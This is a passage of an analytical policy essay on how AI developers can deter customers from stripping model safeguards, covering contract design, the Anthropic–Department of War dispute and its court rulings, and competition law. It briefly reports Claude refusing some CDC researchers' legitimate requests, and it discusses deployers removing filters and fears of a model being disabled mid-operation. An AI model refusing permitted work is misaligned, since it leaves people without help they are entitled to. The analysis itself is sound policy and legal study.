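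Such a panel could settle disputes between developers and deployers. It would bind the developer if the contract said that a suspended service stays off until the panel agrees to restore it, because the developer could no longer give in to a valuable customer. The panel would also have to accept complaints from testers and employees, because otherwise a developer could ignore a violation by not bringing a case.

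The panel would also need to see confidential records, and somebody would have to choose and pay its members. Anthropic has agreed to let outside experts review its risk reports in some circumstances, and says it will choose reviewers without major conflicts of interest and let them see nearly everything. But those reviewers assess Anthropic's own models. A deployer might reasonably object if the developer alone picked the panel, so the two sides would have to choose it jointly.

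Access that expires unless the developer renews it can also help. Suppose the chain's right to use the model ends every six months. Declining to renew is legally simpler than terminating, so K is lower. But in the example, the developer would still renew because it wants the margin, which is also why it wouldn't terminate. Expiry makes a real difference only if renewal requires something the developer can't supply itself, such as a recent test by an independent laboratory showing that the filter works. Without that test result, access ends without a decision by the developer.

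### Users who did nothing wrong

A hospital that removes a safeguard may have thousands of patients who rely on its assistant, and the developer will hesitate to cut them off. Developers found withdrawal easier when few people depended on their models. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite both cases, worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as other products come to depend on them. A deployer can also protect itself from withdrawal by making its assistant hard to do without.

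Fallback service removes some of that protection. The developer could replace the hospital's altered assistant with an older model behind the developer's own filters. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest falling back on ordinary software or human staff, and contacting customers whose work affects people's safety before other customers. Patients would still be served, though less well for a while.

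However, a fallback also softens the punishment, so whether it helps deterrence depends on how much c rises compared with how much the deployer's loss L falls. Without a fallback, the garden chain faced a 40% chance that the developer would act, and a loss of €3m if it did. If a fallback made the developer 90% likely to act, the threat would be at least as strong as long as the loss stayed above about €1.33m.

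O'Brien and colleagues go further and want contracts to require customers to keep their own fallback, especially in critical services. This is sensible for safety, and it makes withdrawal easier for the developer to justify. But it could also weaken the threat, because a customer whose backup is a competitor's model can stay with that model after a ban. A developer that wants to keep its leverage would do better to provide the fallback itself.

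### The fear of hold-up

Customers may resist all of these arrangements because a developer that can easily cut them off for safety reasons can also do so for bad reasons. Once the chain has built its website around the model, it would pay up to €3m to keep access, so the developer could invent a breach and offer to overlook it in return for a higher price, a problem economists call hold-up. When Anthropic blocked the coding company Windsurf, which a competitor planned to buy, it showed customers that they can lose access without having made a model unsafe.

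The fear that the developer will abuse its power weakens the threat even if the developer never does so, because it gives the chain another reason to keep a backup model ready. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to punish someone for taking another step works only if that person believes they will be safe if they stop. A developer therefore has to convince its customers that it will act against violations and that it will leave everyone else alone.

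Oliver Williamson, another economist, studied how companies do this in *Credible Commitments* (1983). His main example is a supplier that can produce more cheaply if it invests in equipment suited to one buyer, but would lose the investment if the buyer cancelled. The buyer can reassure the supplier by offering a "hostage", something valuable that the buyer will lose if it breaks the agreement. Companies can also arrange their relationship so that both would lose something if it ended.

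A developer could deposit money with a third party and agree to lose it if the panel finds that it withdrew access under a false pretext. Suppose the developer could extract €2m from the chain by threatening to leave, and that the panel would recognise the abuse 80% of the time. The deposit would have to exceed €2.5m to make the threat unprofitable. The deposit would also make honest withdrawals a little more expensive. If the panel wrongly ruled against the developer in one case in ten, K would rise by €0.25m. When all twenty other customers are watching, the developer would still gain €2.8m from withdrawing, at a cost of €1.95m, so it would carry out the threat.

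The chain shouldn't receive the forfeited money, because that would give it a reason to provoke a dispute. Williamson noticed that the side holding a hostage may be tempted to find an excuse to keep it, and advised offering something that matters more to the giver than to the receiver. Money that goes to a charity fits well enough.

A developer could give a less demanding assurance by promising not to change the price or any other commercial term while a safety dispute is open. It could still refuse to serve the chain, but it couldn't agree to overlook an unsafe modification in exchange for a higher price or better terms. The promise wouldn't stop a developer from cutting off a customer to help its own competing product, so it suits developers that don't compete with their customers.

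The deployer could also put down a deposit, which it would lose if the panel confirmed that it had removed a safeguard. The developer could then punish the chain without giving up its own margin, which avoids much of the original difficulty. If the developer detects half of all violations and acts on 90% of those, the deposit would have to be a little over €2.2m to outweigh the chain's €1m gain. No garden retailer would agree to that while other developers asked for no deposit, but a bank might if it wanted a gated model and couldn't get one elsewhere.

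## What happens when the deployer is a government?

A private company that deploys a model and dislikes the developer's rules can complain, sue or buy from someone else. A government can also compel the developer to supply it, forbid other firms from dealing with the developer, or order the developer to restrict its models, as the US government did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A developer that sets limits for a government therefore has to expect threats in return.

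The best-documented example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic refused to change two terms of use, and the department ended the relationship. The dispute involved no unsafe modification, and Anthropic didn't withdraw access. Most of the undisputed facts appear in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

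### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which it obtained through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. After 18 months of vetting, it also cleared the company to support Top Secret projects.

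Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed uses such as the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

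Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two bans in emails to the department. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to stay within the law wouldn't rule them out. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

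Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government hasn't disputed it.

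Judge Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Together they were still effective, because exclusion would make Anthropic lose customers and compulsion would make its refusal pointless.

### The exclusion

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during that time. Anthropic therefore couldn't safely withdraw access before the government was ready to stop using it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated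 to defence.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Talks continued, and the next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations for the department, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

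Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The military took longer to stop using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Michael said in November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities", which leaves open whether the department still used it for anything else.

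The department had good substitutes, so m in the deterrence condition, the number of months until a substitute catches up, was probably small. The cost of switching, s, was larger, partly because the department and its cloud providers test every new model before using it. Six months' notice let the department spread that cost and avoid a gap in access. A sudden cutoff in the middle of a war, which the department said it feared, would have cost it far more.

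The department had worse alternatives to Mythos, the model Anthropic was releasing only to chosen organisations. In April, while the department's exclusion was still in force under one of the two laws, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, were also starting to use it. Lin took this as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage. It also suggests that a developer with a capability nobody else offers keeps some leverage even over a government that has publicly condemned it. Anthropic doesn't seem to have used that leverage as a threat, and it helped national security customers with Mythos for free.

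### What refusing cost Anthropic

A developer that stands by its rules loses the margin it earned from the customer, M, and suffers any harm from the customer's retaliation, K. Here M was less than $100 million a year, because the whole contract was worth at most that much. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a loss of two billion would be at least twenty times the contract's annual revenue. Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high figure, but its estimate would have to be far too high to change the comparison.

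Much of the expected loss came from other customers. Over a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role.

Anthropic came through this well. Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, a month after the President's announcement, and in November Anthropic went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker. Few developers could have paid for two lawsuits while their customers considered leaving. A smaller developer with the same principles might have given in before the deadline, and the public would probably never have heard about it.

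Lin wrote that the government's action also served as a public example to deter others, presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. In the earlier invented example, the developer had reason to punish the garden-supply chain because twenty other customers would learn from it. Here the government was the customer, and it had the same incentive to punish a developer. It gave up a model it had praised, but every other developer learned what might happen if they refused.

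### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The two laws use similar language, but the differences decided a good deal.

| | Judge Lin, in California | The D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on sensitive military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
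| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to answer first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
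| Early ruling | 26 March 2026: suspended the measures | 8 April 2026: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September 2026: for the department, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government's whole reasoning rested on a four-page memo by Michael. Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law and a role in approving operations, and because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated the last point as direct evidence of retaliation. The government replied that it would have made the same decision even if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin didn't believe this, because the two bans had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

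The judge also ruled that Section 3252 didn't authorise Hegseth to ban defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But she accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier, and her March order hadn't required it to use Claude.

The appeal court had already shown more deference in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets its AI during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the main opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

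Katsas's argument depends on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic said that Congress meant acts such as sabotage and hidden code, whereas Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority held that this training itself manipulates how the product works, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and that only the effect on the product matters, not the supplier's reason. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions".

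The majority also asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the judges in the majority resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written FASCSA against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying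 on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats that worried it.

Henderson's objection seems strong. On the majority's reading, all the leading developers manipulate their products, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The secretary could then choose which of them to exclude, provided he had reasonable grounds to think the refusals dangerous. That requirement would rule out some exclusions, since a refusal to write obscene poems, for example, wouldn't endanger a military operation. But a developer still couldn't tell in advance which of its safeguards might count against it.

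The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. Anthropic remains shut out of the department's supply chain, but Lin struck down the wider bans. Steptoe noted in October that the department still hadn't posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the narrower exclusion broadly.

The decision may also change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.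 Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but a rehearing is plausible because the panel was divided and the case raises a new question about AI.

### When the power to restrict counts as a risk

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of its lines. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't withdraw access in this way. Anthropic testified that once it hands over the model, it can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't block anything.

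The government offered no evidence against this. By August it had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and Lin concluded that the fear had been unfounded from the start.

This evidence weighs fairly heavily against deterrence. Anthropic had no direct way to discover or stop mass surveillance, so d (the chance of detection) and c (the chance of action) were both close to zero for the model already in use. Anthropic couldn't check whether the department was complying with its two bans, though they could still have influenced officials who take contracts seriously or given an employee grounds to object. But the department didn't need to remove the bans to avoid being cut off during a battle.

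The government kept a second argument, that Anthropic might hide something in a future version of its model, since even experts can't fully see how an AI model works. Michael's memo called this an "unapproved, vendor-side modification". Here the deployer feared that the developer would make the unsafe modification. Lin answered that the department tests every model before using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model.

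The D.C. Circuit took the argument about future models more seriously. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court thought Anthropic had enough influence because it trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might not respond when needed.

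Limits that a developer can't enforce deter very little. But if the ruling stands and the developer sells to the American military, the department may use the developer's ability to enforce its limits as a reason to exclude it.

The majority cited two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin explained that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The other incident concerned an overseas military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in it. According to MeriTalk, the majority thought a dispute over whether the contract allowed this use had left the department unsure how Claude would perform.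 Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

Lin's account makes sabotage look very unlikely, but an officer planning the next operation might still hesitate to rely on a supplier that had asked awkward questions about the last one. A developer could reduce that worry by promising not to interrupt an operation under way and to raise its objections afterwards. It would then be unable to stop harm while it was happening, but it would give up nothing if it couldn't switch the model off anyway.

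### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

Other developers accepted different terms. The evidence for each contract is of a different quality, so the table gives its basis.

| | Anthropic (until 2026) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the safeguards? | Anthropic trains them into the model but can't change a copy already in use | OpenAI says it keeps control of its safety stack | Google reportedly must help adjust its safety settings on request |
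| Can the developer stop a use it objects to? | Only by refusing future models or contracts | OpenAI says it may terminate the contract | Google reportedly has no veto |
| Basis | Evidence the government didn't dispute in court | OpenAI's own public account | Press reports citing unnamed sources |

If the reports about Google are right, deterrence is largely irrelevant under its contract. The government would break no rule by weakening a filter, because Google would have agreed in advance to help. Helping would show Google which settings the government wanted changed, and its engineers could advise against a change, but the contract would give them no grounds to refuse it.

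OpenAI's terms, as the company describes them, give it more control than Anthropic had. The model stays in the cloud, so OpenAI's own filters can block a request without OpenAI having to threaten the customer. In an internal memo that The Information published, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken over his customer, and he had no obvious way of knowing how well OpenAI's filters would work.

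The right to terminate is harder to rely on. The government tried to cut Anthropic off from the entire defence industry over two contract terms, and OpenAI can expect at least as much anger if it ends a contract the military depends on. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could presumably cover OpenAI's safety filters too, because blocking requests affects how the product works. The department accepted OpenAI's terms, but nothing in that reading would stop a later secretary from rejecting them.

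Some employees of OpenAI and Google seem to have seen the danger. The D.C. Circuit lists a brief they filed in their personal capacities in support of Anthropic, along with briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic moral theologians.

### A licence that the supplier can't revoke

Government-wide contract terms could settle whether a developer can withdraw access before a dispute arises. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for many federal agencies, had suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI service on the day of the President's order. In March 2026 it drafted a standard clause for AI contracts that would give the government an irrevocable licence. It revised the draft in June.

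An irrevocable licence is a permission that the supplier can't take back, even if the customer misuses the product. Its effect would depend on where the model runs. A hosted model needs somebody to keep the computers running, so the government would need a promise of continued supply as well as a licence to guarantee service. On an isolated military network, revoking the licence is one of the few steps the developer could still take, and an irrevocable licence would rule it out.

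A developer could still decline to sell the next model, unless the contract covered future versions. But a military that has built its planning tools around one model may be content to keep using it for a long time.

The government has a fair reason to want some protection of this kind, because an agency that has spent years building on a model is exposed to hold-up, just as the garden chain was. A narrower clause would deal with that by letting the supplier revoke the licence only after an independent panel had confirmed a listed violation, and by requiring it to keep the service running for a fixed period while the agency moved to a replacement.

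### Who should have the last word?

The government's main argument is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them chose the head of an AI company. After the April ruling, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the military and its commander-in-chief, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. If Congress allows a use of AI that a company finds dangerous, the company can try to persuade Congress to change the law.

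The second argument concerns soldiers who depend on the product. Katsas, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), described the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, similarly objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty created when a supplier of something essential keeps control over lawful military uses.

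Michael told CNBC in November that the restrictions also affect companies in the department's supply chain. Those companies make weapons, he said, so a model they can't use for weapons development is useless to them. This would be a serious problem if Anthropic's terms were as he described, but according to RedState's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic allowed weapons development but not lethal autonomous weapons.

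Developers can reply that they know their models' weaknesses better than their customers do. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude couldn't yet be trusted with them, much as a manufacturer might warn that a cable won't hold a certain weight. He didn't claim that such weapons are always wrong. The military tests its models and may disagree, but punishing suppliers for such warnings would be unwise, because the next supplier may then not disclose its doubts.

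The objection to mass surveillance is more political, because a democracy would normally want its legislature to decide how far the government may watch its citizens. Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, and many people would agree with him. The better defence of Anthropic's position is that a company needn't sell its product for every legal purpose, just as a printer can turn down a legal pamphlet without claiming any authority over its author.

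This defence works best for limits that the customer knows about when it signs. A meeting on 4 December 2025 gives some support to the government's complaint about a veto. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said there that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. No commander wants to wait for a company to answer a call. Still, the call could only have loosened the rule. Without that option, the ban would have applied with no exceptions, and the department could have planned accordingly or bought another model.

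The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin accepts that the department may buy its AI elsewhere. If Hegseth had let the contract lapse and hired OpenAI, neither would have had much to object to. They disagree about whether the government may also label the company a danger to national security, which affects the company's other customers.

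A developer that limits how a government uses its model will rarely prevent the use it objects to. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and at least one was ready to sign within hours. By refusing, a developer mainly keeps its own model out of the work and lets the public know what the customer asked for. It can do both only if it would lose just the contract and not a large part of its business.

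## When does the law stop a supplier from using access as a threat?

A private company that loses access can sue the developer, though it can't shut the developer out of a whole industry. It might argue that the developer abused its market power under competition law or broke their contract. The best precedent is the European Union's case against Google, which for years licensed its apps only to phone makers that promised not to sell unapproved versions of Android. In July 2026 the EU's highest court upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion for this and related practices.

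### How Google kept phone makers in line

Google publishes the source code of Android, its operating system for phones, and anyone may copy and change it to make their own version, called a fork. The published code doesn't include Google's own apps, such as Google Search and the Play Store, so a phone maker needs a licence to install them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026), from at least 2011 Google gave this licence only to makers that signed an anti-fragmentation agreement. The agreement required every Android device they sold to meet Google's compatibility standard, even devices without Google's apps.

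Google had a reasonable motive for some of its restrictions. An app written for one version of Android may fail on another, which frustrates both developers and users. Google wrote on its Android Developers Blog (2011) that device makers were free to customise Android, but that nobody could expect apps to work flawlessly across incompatible devices.

In September 2012, Acer cancelled a launch event in China for a phone that ran Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Acer Nukes Smartphone Launch Due to Google Threat* quotes Alibaba as saying that Google had threatened to end its Android cooperation with Acer if the launch went ahead.

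Google defended the outcome in a statement reproduced in 9to5Google's *Google blocked Acer from using Aliyun*. Google said that incompatible versions of Android "weaken the ecosystem" and that members of the Open Handset Alliance, its group of Android companies, had promised not to ship them. Acer was a member. Andy Rubin, who ran Android, argued that Aliyun was derived from Android but wasn't compatible with it. Alibaba replied that it wanted to build a system that was truly open, unlike Android.

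If Alibaba's account is right, the threat was strong on every term of the deterrence condition. Google was certain to notice a phone on public sale. Acer risked its whole Android business for one new phone. Google would probably have lost little by carrying out the threat, since most of Acer's customers could have bought another company's Android phone.

The European investigation also documented deals that never happened, and the AI disputes have no such record. Amazon had its own Android fork, Fire OS, and looked for phone makers to build devices with it. Six of the largest refused and told Amazon they were worried about clearly breaching their agreements with Google. Fire OS also lacked the Play Store, which may have hurt it just as much. But the agreements had closed those makers off to Amazon, and Google's threat had kept large companies from selling a modified product, even though Google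 mostly didn't have to carry it out.

However, the modified product wasn't dangerous. The same threat would have stopped good forks as easily as bad ones, because Google decided which versions to approve.

### Where the courts drew the line

In 2018 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €4.343 billion for four abuses. Google had required phone makers to install Google Search and its Chrome browser to get the Play Store, had imposed the anti-fragmentation agreements, and had paid some companies not to install competing search engines. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Google Android* (2026), the General Court annulled the finding about payments in 2022 and set the fine at €4.125 billion, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026. The fine covers the three remaining abuses together, so it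 doesn't show how much was for the anti-fragmentation agreements alone.

The European Commission objected to Google's compatibility rules only because they also covered phones without Google's apps. Google could therefore refuse to put its apps on an incompatible phone, but it couldn't withhold them from all of a maker's phones just because one model ran a fork of Android.

The courts condemned the part of the arrangement that deterred makers most, which was its extension to their other phones. A maker that lost Google's apps only on the phone with the fork would lose nothing it had counted on, because that phone was never going to have them.

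Google offered several justifications, and the General Court rejected them all. It argued that phones with its apps needed to be compatible with one another, but that didn't justify a ban on phones without them. Google also wanted to protect its reputation, but it could have done so by reserving the name "Android" for approved devices, which would have restricted competition less. It gave no detailed evidence that this would fail. Google's internal documents also showed that it had designed the agreements partly to deprive forks of a market. The Court of Justice didn't weigh these justifications again, since it hears appeals only on points of law.

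A supplier can also benefit considerably from an unlawful threat before a court stops it. Acer cancelled its phone in 2012, and the case ended 14 years later, though Google says it changed its agreements after the 2018 decision. Financial Express' *Europe’s top court upholds Google’s €4.1 billion antitrust fine* puts the fine at less than 3% of the annual profit of Google's parent company.

### Would safety be a better justification?

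A developer that requires a filter on its own model is doing what Google did when it required compatibility on phones with its own apps. But suppose the garden-supply chain keeps that filter and also runs a downloaded model without one in its phone app. If a dominant developer threatened to withdraw its own model unless the chain added a filter to the downloaded one, it would be using the method the courts condemned, even if its safety concern was sincere.

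Safety may not be enough to justify withdrawing access, though it seems a weightier reason than compatibility because an unsafe assistant can harm people who never chose to use it. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), Hilti, a maker of nail guns, had limited cartridge supplies for customers who wanted to use other companies' nails, which it said were dangerous. It had never complained to the British authorities about those nails. The court answered that Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and that it wasn't a dominant company's job to remove products it considered dangerous.

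Hilti also sold nails, so acting on its safety concern protected its sales. A developer has a better case when someone removes the filter from its own model, because it isn't trying to drive out a competitor's product. It could strengthen that case by reporting the danger to any authority that might act.

### When one developer refuses

In Europe and the United States, a company without much market power is generally free to choose its customers. The EU's rules on abuse apply only to a dominant company, roughly one that can set its terms without worrying much about competitors or customers. Our retailer has several suppliers to choose from, so it would struggle to show that any of them was dominant.

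A bank that uses a gated cyber model might be able to show that the developer is dominant. The lack of a good substitute suggests dominance, and it also increases the deployer's loss if access is withdrawn. The law is therefore most likely to restrict the threat where the threat works best.

According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), the Commission assesses a dominant company's conduct in three steps. It asks whether the company was competing on the merits, then whether its conduct could restrict competition, and finally whether the conduct was objectively necessary or brought benefits that made up for the harm. The company has to prove this justification.

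Whether a dominant company must supply another business depends partly on whether that business can manage without what the company built. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said the newspaper would have to show that the network was indispensable, which was hard because it could also sell papers by post or in shops.

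The court was less strict in February 2025, in a case about an electric-car charging app that Google had kept off Android Auto, its system for car screens. Because Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps, the app's owner didn't have to prove that access to it was indispensable. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the judgment as creating a separate category of abuse for restrictions on access. An AI developer's interface is also meant for other companies to use, so a customer cut off by a dominant developer probably wouldn't have to prove indispensability either.

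Under the same judgment, a threat to the platform's security can justify a refusal. Similarly, when the European Commission ordered Google in 2026 to share search data with other companies, it allowed Google to first assess whether sharing data with a particular company would pose serious cybersecurity risks.

Cutting off an existing customer is legally riskier than turning away a new one. In *United Brands* (1978), a dominant banana supplier stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had helped to advertise a competitor's bananas. The Court of Justice accepted that a dominant company may defend its interests if its response is proportionate, but found that stopping supply was excessive.

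American law leaves a single company more freedom. Even a monopolist can usually refuse to deal with another company, and the exceptions are narrow. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of a resort's four mountains ended a joint ski pass with the owner of the fourth. It also refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company because it had given up income, apparently to hurt a competitor. In *Trinko* (2004), however, the court said that *Aspen Skiing* was at or near the outer limit of liability.

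A developer is far from that limit when it drops a garden retailer, and a little closer when it drops a company whose product competes with its own, as happened in the Cursor dispute. American courts are also stricter when a supplier sets conditions on its customers' dealings with other suppliers. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper that refused advertisements from local businesses if they also advertised on a new radio station.

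### When several developers refuse together

Developers may want to act together so that a banned customer can't move to a competitor. But agreements between competitors carry much more legal risk than decisions by one company, and they can be illegal in both the EU and the US even if none of the companies is dominant.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how American antitrust law applies to a joint pause in AI development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply. The same distinction between separate and joint decisions holds for a refusal to supply.

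In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild inspected the shops and ran tribunals to hear disputes and appeals. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941) the Supreme Court still found the boycott unlawful, and held that it would have been unlawful even if the copying was wrongful. Courts have since become more willing to consider the reasons for a joint refusal, especially if the companies don't control something that others need to compete, but the leading AI developers might well control such a thing.

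Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. Felstead describes *Professional Engineers* (1978), in which an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

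Developers take less legal risk by sharing facts about a customer than by deciding together whether to supply it. An independent laboratory could test the chain's filter and publish the result, and each developer could then decide for itself whether to supply the chain. The developers would have to avoid discussing their plans, because a court can infer an agreement from conversations followed by identical refusals.

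AI companies want more protection than this. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that they asked Congress and the regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" because he suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the existing leaders from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Developers can also describe a specific plan to the department and ask whether it would object.

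In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a narrower exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies agree to limit the release, deployment or use of AI if their only purpose was to reduce listed security risks, such as AI helping people with biological or cyber weapons. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing first, and prove they had acted in good faith if they were sued.

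The bill's separate exemption for exchanging information expressly doesn't permit a boycott. The exemption for agreements has no such limit, so it might cover a joint refusal to supply a bank that had stripped the safeguards from a cyber model. It wouldn't cover a refusal to supply a garden retailer over bad advice about slug bait, because that isn't on the list. The developers could also lose the exemption if the refusal helped their own products by more than an insubstantial amount.

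Even supporters of clearer rules worry about joint decisions on access. Comments from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, quote a proposal to deny protection to "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification". A failed filter test would count as a technical justification, but general distrust of the customer would not.

### What the contract requires

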